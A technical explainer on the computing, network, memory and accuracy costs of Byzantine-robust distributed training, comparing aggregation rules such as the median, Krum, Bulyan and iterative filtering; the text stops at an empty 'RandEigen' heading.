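# The cost of Byzantine-robust machine learning, and whether it is practical

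## Training with unreliable machines, and what counts as a cost

Byzantine-robust machine learning methods train one model on many machines when some of those machines may send wrong or hostile results. Large models need more computation than one machine can supply, so engineers spread the work over dozens of processors, or a hundred thousand in the biggest runs, and each added machine is another that can fail. Robust methods avoid the assumption, built into ordinary training software, that every machine's results are correct. This protection takes extra time, network traffic, computation and energy, and sometimes reduces accuracy. Whether it is practical depends on the size of these costs and on the failures or attacks a particular user has to guard against.

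### How many machines train one model

A model contains d adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, as small as possible. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer takes a small random batch of training examples and calculates the gradient, a list of d numbers showing how each parameter should change to lower the loss. It then updates the parameters:

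x_new = x_old − γ · g

Here x is the list of parameters, g is the gradient and γ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Because the batch is a sample, g is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. The noise largely cancels over thousands of steps.

Calculating gradients takes most of the effort, and it divides easily. Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020), in *Garfield*, a software library for robust training, describe the usual arrangement, in which one machine, the parameter server, holds the model and n other machines, the workers, calculate gradients. Each round has four steps:

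1. The server sends the current parameters to every worker.
2. Each worker takes its share of the batch, b/n examples out of b, and calculates a gradient on them.
3. Each worker sends its gradient to the server.
4. The server averages the n gradients and updates the parameters.

The average equals the gradient that one machine would compute on the whole batch, so dividing the work doesn't change the result. In many data centres, workers average gradients among themselves without a server, using an operation called all-reduce, whose traffic per worker hardly grows with n. This method computes the same average and still requires trusting every worker.

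All the costs that follow are for one example, in which twenty workers train a model with one billion parameters. At four bytes per number, each gradient is 4 GB. Four of the workers may misbehave, and nobody knows which. In the usual notation, n = 20, f = 4 and d = 1,000,000,000. The worker counts are close to those in published experiments. Guerraoui and colleagues, for example, ran 18 workers with 3 possibly faulty, though their largest model was about an eighth the size of this one.

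### What a Byzantine fault covers

In distributed computing, a machine has a Byzantine fault when it may depart from its instructions in any way. The name comes from a 1982 allegory about Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan of attack. Guerraoui and colleagues list software bugs, hardware defects, corrupted data, lost messages and deliberate attacks as possible causes. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) adds stalled processes and biases in how the data reaches the workers.

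Theorists usually assume the worst of these causes. In the model that Blanchard and colleagues use, the Byzantine workers know the server's aggregation method, see every honest gradient before choosing their own, and cooperate with one another. A guarantee against such workers also holds when the fault is only a broken chip. But an operator whose only problem is broken chips may then take on the overhead of defending against coordinated attackers.

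Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Can Machines Learn Robustly, Privately, and Efficiently?*, distinguish attackers who corrupt a worker's training data from those who control the messages it sends. An attacker who controls the messages can send any list of numbers. Data poisoning is more limited because the worker still follows the procedure and sends a true gradient, though one computed on the wrong examples. Allouah and colleagues call data poisoning the weaker threat but also the realistic and prevalent one.

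### Why one worker can move the average anywhere

For example, five workers might train a model with a single parameter. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so a sensible update is about 1.0. The fifth worker can force an update of −10 by sending 5 × (−10) − 4 = −54, where 4 is the sum of the honest values. The server averages the five values to get (4 − 54)/5 = −10, and the model takes a large step in the wrong direction.

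The same arithmetic applies to each parameter separately, so in a model with a billion parameters one worker can choose all billion entries of the average. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that a single Byzantine worker can force any output from any fixed weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero. The server could prevent this by giving the bad worker a weight of zero, but only if it knew which worker that was. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also starts from the fact that one failure can completely skew the average and so defeat the algorithm.

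Errors can also be accidental. If a faulty chip puts the value 10,000,000 into one entry of one gradient, an average over twenty workers moves that entry by 500,000. Limiting the size of each gradient would stop this accident and the crude attack above, but it would not stop a worker that shifts the average slightly in the same wrong direction every round.

### Replication, and why machine learning looked for something cheaper

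Distributed computing had an answer to Byzantine faults long before machine learning needed one. State machine replication gives several machines the same inputs in the same order, compares their outputs and accepts the one that a majority produced. Outvoting f wrong machines takes 2f + 1 copies, since the f + 1 honest ones then form a majority. (That count assumes someone trustworthy to collect the votes. Without that, and without digital signatures, the classical requirement is 3f + 1.)

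For f = 4, nine workers must calculate every gradient. Twenty shares of the batch then need 180 gradient calculations instead of 20, so the same twenty machines take about nine times as long over each round. Blanchard and colleagues argue that having all the machines agree on the data and repeat the heavy calculation defeats the purpose of distributing the work. They add that if the machines agree only on which update to apply, they cannot check whether it was calculated correctly from real data.

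Replication multiplies computation even without voting. *SPARe* (2026), which proposes a way to keep very large training jobs running through machine failures, states that traditional replication with r copies takes r times the normal computation.

Voting also requires the results from honest copies to match to the last bit, which graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, do not guarantee by default. To compare runs on different servers, engineers at Meta had to switch off optimisations in the attention calculation, force a numerical library to use deterministic algorithms and disable its automatic tuning (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Such settings generally slow the computation somewhat.

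Running two copies takes less computation than running nine, but a mismatch shows only that something is wrong, not which copy to believe. Even the overhead of running every operation twice had kept the method out of large-scale use, according to *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026). *SpareTrain* reduces that overhead to between 3 and 14 per cent by using GPU time that would otherwise be idle.

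Machine learning can avoid the vote that a bank ledger needs, because a gradient, unlike a ledger entry, doesn't have to be exactly right. It is already an estimate, and a slightly different estimate still trains the model. When honest workers draw their examples from the same data, their gradients cluster around the true one. The server can therefore have each worker calculate a different share of the work once, and replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, a formula that limits how far f bad gradients can move the result. The median is a simple example. For the five values above, it returns 1.0 whether the bad worker sends −54 or −54 million. This approach avoids calculating any gradient twice, but it has other costs.

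### Five costs

Aggregation takes computing time. Averaging the twenty gradients in the example takes about 20 billion additions. Some robust rules compare every pair of gradients, which means 190 comparisons between lists of a billion numbers each. The workers may have to wait while the server finishes.

With a parameter server, 80 GB of gradients arrive over the network in each round and 80 GB of parameters leave. A link of 100 gigabits per second would need 6.4 seconds for each direction. An unprotected parameter server has the same traffic, but it can be replaced with all-reduce, which passes partial sums from machine to machine. Most robust rules can't use all-reduce because they need the individual gradients, which a partial sum has already combined. Anyone who also distrusts the server must run several servers and send all the gradients to each one.

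Another cost is the extra gradients needed to reach the same error. Averaging twenty independent gradients divides the variance of their noise by twenty. A rule that discards four of them divides it by about sixteen, so when noise limits progress, training needs roughly a quarter more rounds, even if every worker is honest. Rules that keep fewer gradients need even more rounds.

Robustness can cause a loss of accuracy that further training cannot repair. Allouah and colleagues give the example of an income census. The median resists false reports, but a few very high earners pull the true average well above it, so the median is a poor estimate of the average even when everyone is truthful. Similarly, when honest workers hold different kinds of data, the aggregation rule treats an honest worker with unusual gradients much as it treats a dishonest one. Guerraoui and colleagues found accuracy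 losses of up to 10 per cent in Byzantine-resilient systems and none in systems that protect only against crashes.

Energy use partly follows from the other four, since more calculation and longer runs use more electricity, but it still needs to be measured separately. A GPU waiting for a slow server draws some power, but less than a busy one, so a run that takes twice as long may not use twice the energy. Adding machines can also shorten a run while increasing its total energy use.

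### Slower than what?

Researchers often report throughput, the number of model updates a system completes per second. It is easy to measure, but it reflects only aggregation time and network traffic, and leaves out extra gradients, lost accuracy and energy. Suppose an unprotected system makes 10 updates per second and reaches 90 per cent accuracy after 10,000 updates, in 1,000 seconds. A robust system makes 8 updates per second, so its throughput is 20 per cent lower. If its updates are noisier and it needs 15,000 of them, it takes 1,875 seconds, nearly twice as long. If its accuracy levels off at 88 per cent, it never reaches 90 per cent. The time taken to reach a given accuracy reflects both the extra updates and the lost accuracy, but not the energy, and the comparison depends on the accuracy chosen.

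The baseline matters just as much. An unprotected system stops or fails when a machine does. A crash-tolerant system survives machines that stop, but accepts whatever values the running machines send. In the crash-tolerant baseline that Guerraoui and colleagues built, several copies of the server receive all the gradients, and the workers switch to the next copy when the current one stops responding. They put the overhead of Byzantine resilience at 22 per cent on GPUs relative to that baseline. A comparison with an unprotected system would also include the overhead of running the extra servers.

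For large runs, the fairer measure of Byzantine protection's cost is what it adds to a system that already tolerates crashes, because nobody would choose to train without crash tolerance. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. If each failure halts the whole job for 10 minutes, only 44 per cent of the time goes into training. Their crash-tolerant design divides the machines into large groups, drops the group that contains a failure and lets the others continue, which raises the figure to 80 per cent. The groups work on different data and add their gradients together, so a wrong gradient from a machine that keeps running still enters the sum.

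### Three places where the problem arises

In a data centre one organisation controls all the machines, and most of the danger is accidental. The typical case is silent data corruption. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without an error signal. One corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every worker, and its origin is hard to trace because the gradients are mixed together (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). On a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions, 5.5 per cent of the total, to numerical errors or silent corruption, and traced all 37 to seven host machines. Software bugs caused another 48 interruptions.

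Hardware faults can also corrupt training without interrupting it. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 18 detected incidents of silent corruption, on 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. Only three of the incidents showed up as training failures. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days, which is consistent with an estimate by Google's Gemini team, cited by Xia and colleagues, of one every week or two. The standard synthetic tests used to check hardware beforehand miss more than 60 per cent of defective devices, according to *SDCs in the Wild*, another ByteDance study.

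In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn as faulty. They found that most gradient errors were small, but some runs ended with different weights or showed sudden jumps in the loss. A data centre has far fewer bad machines than the running example, in which a fifth of the workers may be conspiring, and its bad machines do not coordinate.

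Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stays with its owners. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes a "cross-silo" form, among organisations, from a "cross-device" form, on phones and similar equipment. It mentions that Apple uses the cross-device form for its keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". A cross-silo project may have as few as two participants but more often has dozens or hundreds, while a cross-device project can have millions or more, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021). The coordinator does not control these machines and cannot inspect their data. Replication with voting suits this setting poorly, because several participants would need copies of the same private examples. Data also differs among honest participants, since hospitals see different patients and people type different messages, so robust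 rules are more likely to reduce accuracy.

Open participation goes further and lets strangers join. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet connections, with participants free to come and go. The project rewards participants for contributing computation, which gives them a reason to fake it, for instance by copying someone else's update. A validator tests a sample of the updates by measuring the model's loss on a little data before and after applying each one. A participant whose update reduces the loss on random data more than on the data assigned to it gets a negative score. The system also rescales the updates by their median size so that no single one can dominate the average. Because bandwidth is scarce, participants compress what they send by a factor of more than 146.

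## The computing time of robust aggregation rules

The time the server takes to apply a robust aggregation rule depends on the number of gradients, n (one per worker), and the length of each, d. Averaging takes about nd additions, so its running time is O(nd). This notation describes how running time grows and ignores constant factors. When n doubles, an O(nd) rule takes twice as long and an O(n²d) rule takes four times as long.

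### Rules that treat each parameter separately

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values that the workers sent for each parameter and keeps the middle one. With at least 2f + 1 workers, the honest values are in the majority, so the middle value can't lie outside their range.

The trimmed mean also sorts the n values, but it discards the f largest and the f smallest and averages the rest. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for testing robust rules, gives an example with three honest workers and one Byzantine worker. For the first parameter, the honest workers send 1, 4 and 7, which average 4, and the Byzantine worker sends the negative of that average, −4. The rule drops −4 and 7 and averages 1 and 4 to get 2.5. A plain average would give 2, so trimming removes only a quarter of the error here. The rule would still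 return 2.5 if the Byzantine worker sent −4 million.

Sorting n values takes about n log n steps, so Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, give the computing time of both rules as O(nd log n). The median can be found without a full sort, and El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, list its computing time as O(nd).

### Rules that treat each gradient as a whole

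The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n gradients. No formula gives it directly, so the server approximates it in repeated passes, usually with Weiszfeld's algorithm. Each pass starts from a guess, measures its distance to every gradient, and averages the gradients, weighting each by one divided by its distance so that distant gradients have less influence. That average becomes the next guess. Each pass takes O(nd) time.

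Centred clipping also works in passes. The server keeps a reference vector, usually the result of the previous round, and subtracts it from each gradient. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen limit to that limit, then averages the differences and adds the average to the reference. In one pass, no worker can move the result by more than the limit divided by n. The original proof holds only when at most one worker in ten is Byzantine, so it doesn't cover the running example of 4 in 20.

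Krum selects one of the gradients it receives. A simpler rule would select the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two Byzantine workers can defeat it together. One sends a gradient so remote that it drags the centre of the whole group away, and the other sends a gradient at the new centre. Krum prevents this by ignoring remote gradients:

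1. Calculate the squared distance between every pair of gradients.
2. For each gradient, add up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The total is its score.
3. Output the gradient with the lowest score.

Suppose four honest workers send the one-dimensional gradients 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and a hostile worker sends −54. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours.

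| Worker | Gradient | Two nearest | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.08 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.9 and 1.3 | 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.08 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.20 |
| E (hostile) | −54 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 2,992.09 + 3,014.01 | 6,006.10 |

B and C tie, and Krum breaks ties by worker number, so it outputs B's 0.9. The honest average is 1.0.

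A cleverer attacker would send 0.8. Its squared distances to 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.01 each, for a score of 0.02, while the best honest score is 0.05, so Krum outputs the attacker's gradient. But the attacker wins only by sending a value close to the honest ones, and the proof by Blanchard and colleagues rests on this. Every honest gradient has f + 1 workers outside its neighbourhood, at least one of them honest. Its neighbours, including any Byzantine ones, are therefore no further away than some honest gradient. A Byzantine gradient must score at least as low as the honest gradients to be chosen, so the spread of the honest gradients limits how far it can be from the true gradient. The argument requires n to exceed 2f + 2.

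Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores instead of keeping only the lowest-scoring one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use m = n − f − 2, the largest value their proof allows, while *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) uses n − f. Computing the distances between gradients dominates the running time with either value.

Minimum-diameter averaging considers every possible group of n − f gradients, finds the largest distance between two members of each group, and averages the group in which that distance is smallest. Blanchard and colleagues rejected this approach because it takes exponential time. With 20 workers and f = 4, however, there are only 4,845 groups of 16, and checking them takes about 580,000 look-ups in a table of distances, a negligible amount of work compared with calculating the distances. With 100 workers and f = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups, too many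 for any server to check.

Bulyan combines selection with trimming. It runs Krum, sets aside the selected gradient, and repeats this on the remaining gradients until it has selected n − 2f. Removing a gradient doesn't change the distances between the others, so the server needs to calculate them only once. For each parameter, Bulyan then takes the median of the selected gradients' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. In the running example, it selects 12 gradients and averages 4 values per parameter. *Flag Aggregator* (Almasi, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the first stage can also use another rule in place of Krum, such as the coordinate-wise median.

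| Rule | What the server outputs | Workers needed | Minimum for f = 4 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean of all gradients | No protection | – | O(nd) |
| Coordinate-wise median | Middle value for each parameter | 2f + 1 | 9 | O(nd log n) |
| Trimmed mean | Mean of the middle n − 2f values for each parameter | 2f + 1 | 9 | O(nd log n) |
| Geometric median | Point with the least total distance to all gradients | 2f + 1 | 9 | O(nd) per pass |
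| Centred clipping | Reference plus the mean of shortened differences | 10f | 40 | O(nd) per pass |
| Krum | Gradient with the lowest score | 2f + 3 | 11 | O(n²(d + log n)) |
| Multi-Krum | Mean of the m lowest-scoring gradients | 2f + 3 | 11 | O(n²(d + log n)) |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | Mean of the tightest group of n − f | 2f + 1 | 9 | O(n²d), plus a search that grows exponentially |
| Bulyan | Mean of the n − 4f selected values nearest the median | 4f + 3 | 19 | O(n²d) |

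These times are for a server that can read the gradients. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a system that keeps individual updates private, compares all pairs of updates even for the trimmed mean, so the computing time of that rule becomes quadratic in n.

Steps added to the basic rules can take longer to compute than the rules themselves. Mixing each gradient with its nearest neighbours before aggregation, which improves accuracy when workers hold different data, takes O(n²d) time. Dahan and Levy propose a faster alternative that runs any robust rule, measures each gradient's distance from the result, and averages the closest gradients. This adds O(nd + n log n) time, about as much as computing a second average.

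### Aggregation compared with calculating the gradients

Whether n² matters depends on how much computation the gradients require. For language models, a common estimate is 6 operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), with 2 to run the model forwards and 4 to work backwards to the gradient. In the running example, a worker that processes 100,000 tokens performs 6 × 10⁹ × 100,000 = 6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

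With twenty workers, Krum compares 190 pairs of gradients. Each comparison takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per parameter, so a model with 10⁹ parameters needs 190 × 3 × 10⁹ = 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations. That is about 0.1 per cent of one worker's calculation and 0.005 per cent of the calculation by all twenty. The single-worker figure is the better guide to delay, because the workers calculate at the same time and then wait for the server.

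With T tokens per worker, the general ratio is:

Krum ÷ one worker's gradient = (3 · n(n − 1)/2 · d) ÷ (6 · T · d) = n(n − 1) ÷ 4T

By operation count, Krum's share of training doesn't depend on the model size d, because a model ten times larger needs ten times as many operations to compute both the distances and the gradients. The share grows when there are more workers or when each worker has less to do. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* that aggregation takes up a growing share of training as models get larger, but the operation count for Krum doesn't support this.

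| Workers | 1,000 tokens each | 10,000 tokens each | 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 200 | 10 times the gradient work | about equal | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | 250 times | 25 times | 2.5 times |

Adding workers without enlarging the batch increases Krum's computing time relative to a worker's gradient calculation, because Krum has more gradients to compare and each worker has fewer tokens to process. If 200 workers instead of 20 share the running example's batch of 2 million tokens, each processes 10,000 tokens, and Krum needs about as many operations as one worker's whole gradient calculation.

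The table assumes that the server runs operations as fast as a worker does, which is optimistic. Gradient calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, for which GPUs have special circuits that run ten or more times faster than their ordinary arithmetic. A server that calculates distances with ordinary arithmetic doesn't get this speedup, and a server with no GPU is slower still. At 1 trillion operations per second, a server takes 0.57 seconds to run Krum's 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations. A worker's GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second calculates its 100,000-token gradient in 1.5 seconds, so the slow server adds more than a third to the calculation time of each round.

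### Memory

Averaging needs little memory because the server can add each gradient to a running total and delete it. But most robust rules must hold all the gradients in memory at once. Twenty gradients of 4 GB each fill the 80 GB of memory on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, and leave no room for the model.

Reading the gradients also takes time, which depends on the program. A program that handles the 190 pairs one after another reads 8 GB for each pair, or 1,520 GB in total. A better program reads each gradient only once, or 80 GB in total. It loads a short slice of all twenty gradients, adds that slice's contribution to all 190 distances, and moves on to the next slice. On a GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second, reading takes the pair-by-pair program 0.5 seconds and the better program 0.03 seconds. On a server whose main memory delivers 300 GB per second, the better program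 needs about 0.3 seconds and the pair-by-pair program 5 seconds, which is more than three times as long as the workers took to compute their gradients.

Several machines can share the computation. A squared distance is a sum over parameters, so each machine can take a fraction of the parameters, calculate 190 partial sums and pass on only those. The median and the trimmed mean are even easier to divide, because they treat each parameter separately. When the gradients arrive over a single link of 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 6.4 seconds, which is longer than any of these calculations.

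With hundreds of workers, the server may save time by shortening the gradients before comparing them. Zuo and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it from d numbers to a much smaller number, k, while approximately preserving the distances between gradients. The server applies the robust rule to the shortened gradients to compute a weight for each worker, then uses those weights to combine the full gradients. For n workers, this reduces Krum's computing time from O(n²d) to O(nd + n²k).

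Approximating the distances loosens the guarantee. A tolerated relative error of ε in the squared distances multiplies the bound on the error caused by Byzantine workers by (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). For 20 workers, 10,000 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of failure, their formula requires k, the number of rows in the matrix, to be about 3,500 for ε = 0.5, which triples the bound, or about 88,000 for ε = 0.1, which raises it by 22 per cent. The matrix also has to consist mostly of zeros to save time, because a full matrix with 3,500 rows would take 3,500 multiplications per parameter for each gradient, while computing the exact distances takes about ten.

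Zuo and colleagues report speed-ups of orders of magnitude on image-recognition tasks. Their method suits Krum and the geometric median but not the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because its random matrix mixes the parameters, which hides an error in any single one.

### Multi-Bulyan: robust and fast?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Multi-Bulyan to show that one rule can be both robust and fast. It follows Bulyan's two stages but discards less information. Each time it runs the selection step, it records both Krum's winner and the Multi-Krum average of the low-scoring gradients. For each parameter, it then takes the median of the winners and averages the Multi-Krum values closest to that median.

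The theorem for Multi-Bulyan, which requires at least 4f + 3 workers, establishes that the rule has a property called strong Byzantine resilience, meaning that training converges and that the error an attacker can cause in any one parameter shrinks as the model grows. It also establishes that the server's computation is O(d) and that, when every worker is honest, training progresses at (n − 2f − 2)/n of the speed of averaging.

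The last two parts measure different things. O(d) describes the server's work per round and treats the number of workers as fixed; with n included, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give O(n²d). The ratio (n − 2f − 2)/n concerns the number of training steps. With 100 workers and f = 1 it is 0.96, close to averaging. With 20 workers and f = 4 it is 0.5, so training needs about twice as many steps, a far larger cost than the 0.1 per cent that the distances add. (The paper's abstract has a more favourable ratio, (n − f)/n, which would be 0.8 here, but the theorem proves only the lower one.)

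El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed their rules against the median supplied by PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They ran the tests on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU, using random gradients of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million numbers and varying the number of workers from 7 to 39. On gradients of 10 million numbers, Multi-Krum was faster than the median with up to 17 workers and Multi-Bulyan with up to 15. On gradients of 100,000 numbers, the limits fell to 7 for Multi-Krum and 9 for Multi-Bulyan. With more workers, both rules were slower than the median because part of their computing time grows with the square of the number of workers.

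An O(n²d) rule can beat an O(nd) rule at these sizes because computing distances takes only additions and multiplications, which a GPU performs in parallel. However, this result doesn't show that the rule is fast in general, because the timing test left out averaging, used one particular implementation of the median, and included no model larger than a hundredth the size of the running example. Multi-Bulyan also could not run with 24 or more workers, because the implementation exhausted the GPU's on-chip memory. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that parameter servers typically had fewer than 20 workers, since more would saturate the network. That was a reasonable defence in 2019, but it doesn't apply to systems that need to combine hundreds of gradients.

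They also trained a small image classifier with 11 honest workers and f = 2. Multi-Krum and Multi-Bulyan almost matched the accuracy of averaging, while the median, which in effect keeps one gradient's worth of information, was visibly less accurate.

### Server timings from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements often rank the rules by speed differently than the formulas predict. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for nine rules with 10 workers per round and a model of about 10,000 parameters, with aggregation on an ordinary processor. Krum took 7 milliseconds per round, Multi-Krum 8, the coordinate-wise median 29, the geometric median 76, Bulyan 402 and the trimmed mean 406. The paper's own rule, which also analyses the directions of past updates, took 1,312.

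The trimmed mean should take about as long as the median according to the formulas, since both sort the same values. In this test it took fourteen times as long, most likely because of how it was coded. Bulyan took almost the same time as the trimmed mean, which suggests that a slow trimming step accounts for most of both times. Fixed overheads can outweigh the arithmetic on a model this small, so these times are a poor guide to how the rules would perform on a model with a billion parameters.

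*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) also traces large differences in computing time to programming. In tests with 20 to 200 participants, versions that calculated all the distances in one batch scaled well. The paper attributes part of their advantage to avoiding loops in Python, a slow programming language.

Timings of the aggregation step alone don't show how much a robust rule lengthens a whole training round. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured complete rounds of federated learning, including training on the devices, data transfer and the server's work. In each round, thirty devices trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition model. A round took 4.07 minutes with averaging and 4.13 minutes with Krum, an increase of 1.5 per cent. Devices in federated learning typically do several steps of training before sending one update, which keeps the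 server's share of the time small.

Peak server memory was also nearly the same, at 1,274.5 MB for averaging and 1,279.0 MB for Krum. The averaging program was evidently storing every update too, since thirty updates of 41.8 MB take up 1,254 MB. Keeping a running total would have needed far less memory. AlignIns, a defence that also stores the signs of every update's entries, used 2,608.6 MB.

Zhang and colleagues propose FL-OA, a method that sends every update to a second organisation, which checks it against its own trusted data. The checks took less computing time than Krum's, but a round lasted 7.54 minutes, 85 per cent longer than with averaging. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to moving the updates between the two servers.

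## Protection that does not weaken as models grow

The limit that a robust rule puts on the influence of Byzantine workers may depend on the model's size, d. For the median and other rules that need little computation, the limit can grow with the square root of d. Stronger rules have a limit that doesn't depend on d, but their first versions were far too slow for anything except small models.

### How small errors add up

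Suppose sixteen honest workers send values for one parameter that scatter around a true value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and four Byzantine workers all send a huge number. The median of the twenty values has ten honest values below it and six above, so it is about 0.3. An error of 0.3 in one parameter does little harm.

But the four workers can do the same to all d parameters. The total error is then the Euclidean length of the vector of errors, √(d × 0.3²) = 0.3√d.

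| Parameters | Error in each | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 million | 0.3 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | about 9,500 |

The noise in honest gradients adds up in the same way, so each honest gradient in the billion-parameter model is a distance of about 31,600 from the true gradient. But this noise points in a different direction each round and mostly cancels over many rounds, while attackers can push in the same direction every time.

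Choosing a different kind of median doesn't solve the problem. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that when all the bad gradients are off in the same direction, the geometric median can also have an error of around ε√d, where ε = f/n is the share of Byzantine workers.

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, call the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest gradients its bias. A rule is robust if it guarantees that

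bias ≤ β · √V

where V is the variance of the honest gradients along the direction in which they spread most. The factor β measures the protection, and smaller is better. In a weak aggregator, β grows with d. In a strong one, it doesn't. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, give β as roughly √(εd) for the median, trimmed mean and geometric median, and roughly √ε for strong rules. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine and a billion parameters, those expressions come to about 14,000 and 0.45, leaving out constant factors.

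No rule can reduce the error below about √ε if it assumes only that the variance of the honest gradients is bounded. Diakonikolas and Kane argue that attackers can make two honest populations with different averages look identical to the server, so it cannot determine which average is right.

### Iterative filtering

Discarding gradients that lie unusually far from the rest fails as a defence because honest gradients are themselves far from the true one. With 10,000 parameters and a standard deviation of 1 in each, an honest gradient lies about √10,000 = 100 from the true gradient. Byzantine workers can send gradients at that same distance, all in the same direction, without having them discarded. If these make up a fifth of the total, they move the average by 20.

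The server can still detect the bad gradients as a group, because they raise the variance along the direction of the attack. Honest gradients have a variance of about 1 in that direction when there are enough of them, while the bad ones add 0.2 × 100² = 2,000. In general, if a share ε of the gradients moves the average by δ, those gradients must lie δ/ε from the honest average on average, which adds at least δ²/ε to the variance. Bad gradients that point in random directions don't raise the variance this much in any one direction, but they largely cancel out, so the server can safely leave them in.

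Iterative filtering uses this fact. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised version:

1. Find the direction along which the gradients vary most, and the variance along it.
2. If that variance is below a preset threshold, stop and output the average of the remaining gradients.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each gradient lies from the average along that direction.
4. Remove each gradient with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance. The furthest gradient always goes.
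5. Return to step 1, for at most 2f passes.

The server recomputes the direction on every pass because attackers may have spread their gradients over several directions. The filter also removes some honest gradients, but the proof requires only that it removes at least as many malicious gradients as honest ones on average, and that losing a few honest gradients barely changes the mean of the rest.

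Older strong rules, such as the Tukey median, take time that grows exponentially with d. Polynomial-time rules arrived around 2016, but Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) judged that these still needed too much time and data to be practical in high dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* presents their proposed refinements to reduce both.

### Why filtering costs n times d squared

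The standard way to find the direction of greatest variance starts with the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per parameter. Each of its d² entries measures how two parameters vary together across the n gradients and takes n multiplications to compute. Building the table therefore takes nd² multiplications, before the search for the direction begins.

For a model with a billion parameters, the table has 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, they take up 4 exabytes, the combined memory of 50 million H100 GPUs. With twenty workers, filling the table takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. This would take 28 hours on a GPU that calculates one worker's gradient in 1.5 seconds. Filtering with f = 4 may need eight passes in every training round.

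Lee and colleagues' statement that all earlier strong rules need at least nd² time holds for programs that build the covariance matrix, but a server with few workers doesn't have to build it. Twenty gradients, measured from their average, vary in at most 19 independent directions, so the server can find the largest variance from a 20-by-20 table of the dot products between them. Computing this table takes time proportional to n²d, about as long as computing Krum's distances. Choudhary and colleagues also mention approximate methods with that running time. Building the covariance matrix is faster only when gradients outnumber parameters.

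### Splitting the gradient into chunks

The tested implementations of strong rules did build the matrix, but kept it small by splitting each gradient into chunks, typically of 1,000 parameters, and filtering each chunk separately. With chunks of C parameters, the computation falls from nd² to about ndC. Lee and colleagues give a higher figure, ndC², because they include a full decomposition of each small matrix.

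Splitting the gradient into chunks loses the guarantee. The filter limits the error within each chunk, but these errors add up across chunks, just as the median's errors add up across parameters. With m chunks, the total error can be √m times the error of one. A model with a billion parameters has a million chunks, so the limit is 1,000 times looser and again grows with √d. Choudhary and colleagues showed that this loss matters in practice. In several of their tests, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to below 10 per cent when a fifth of the gradients were corrupted.

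Larger chunks weaken the guarantee less but take longer. For an image classifier with only about 262,000 parameters, Lee and colleagues timed a training step at about 35 seconds with chunks of 1,000 parameters and 263 seconds with chunks of 5,000.

### RandEigen

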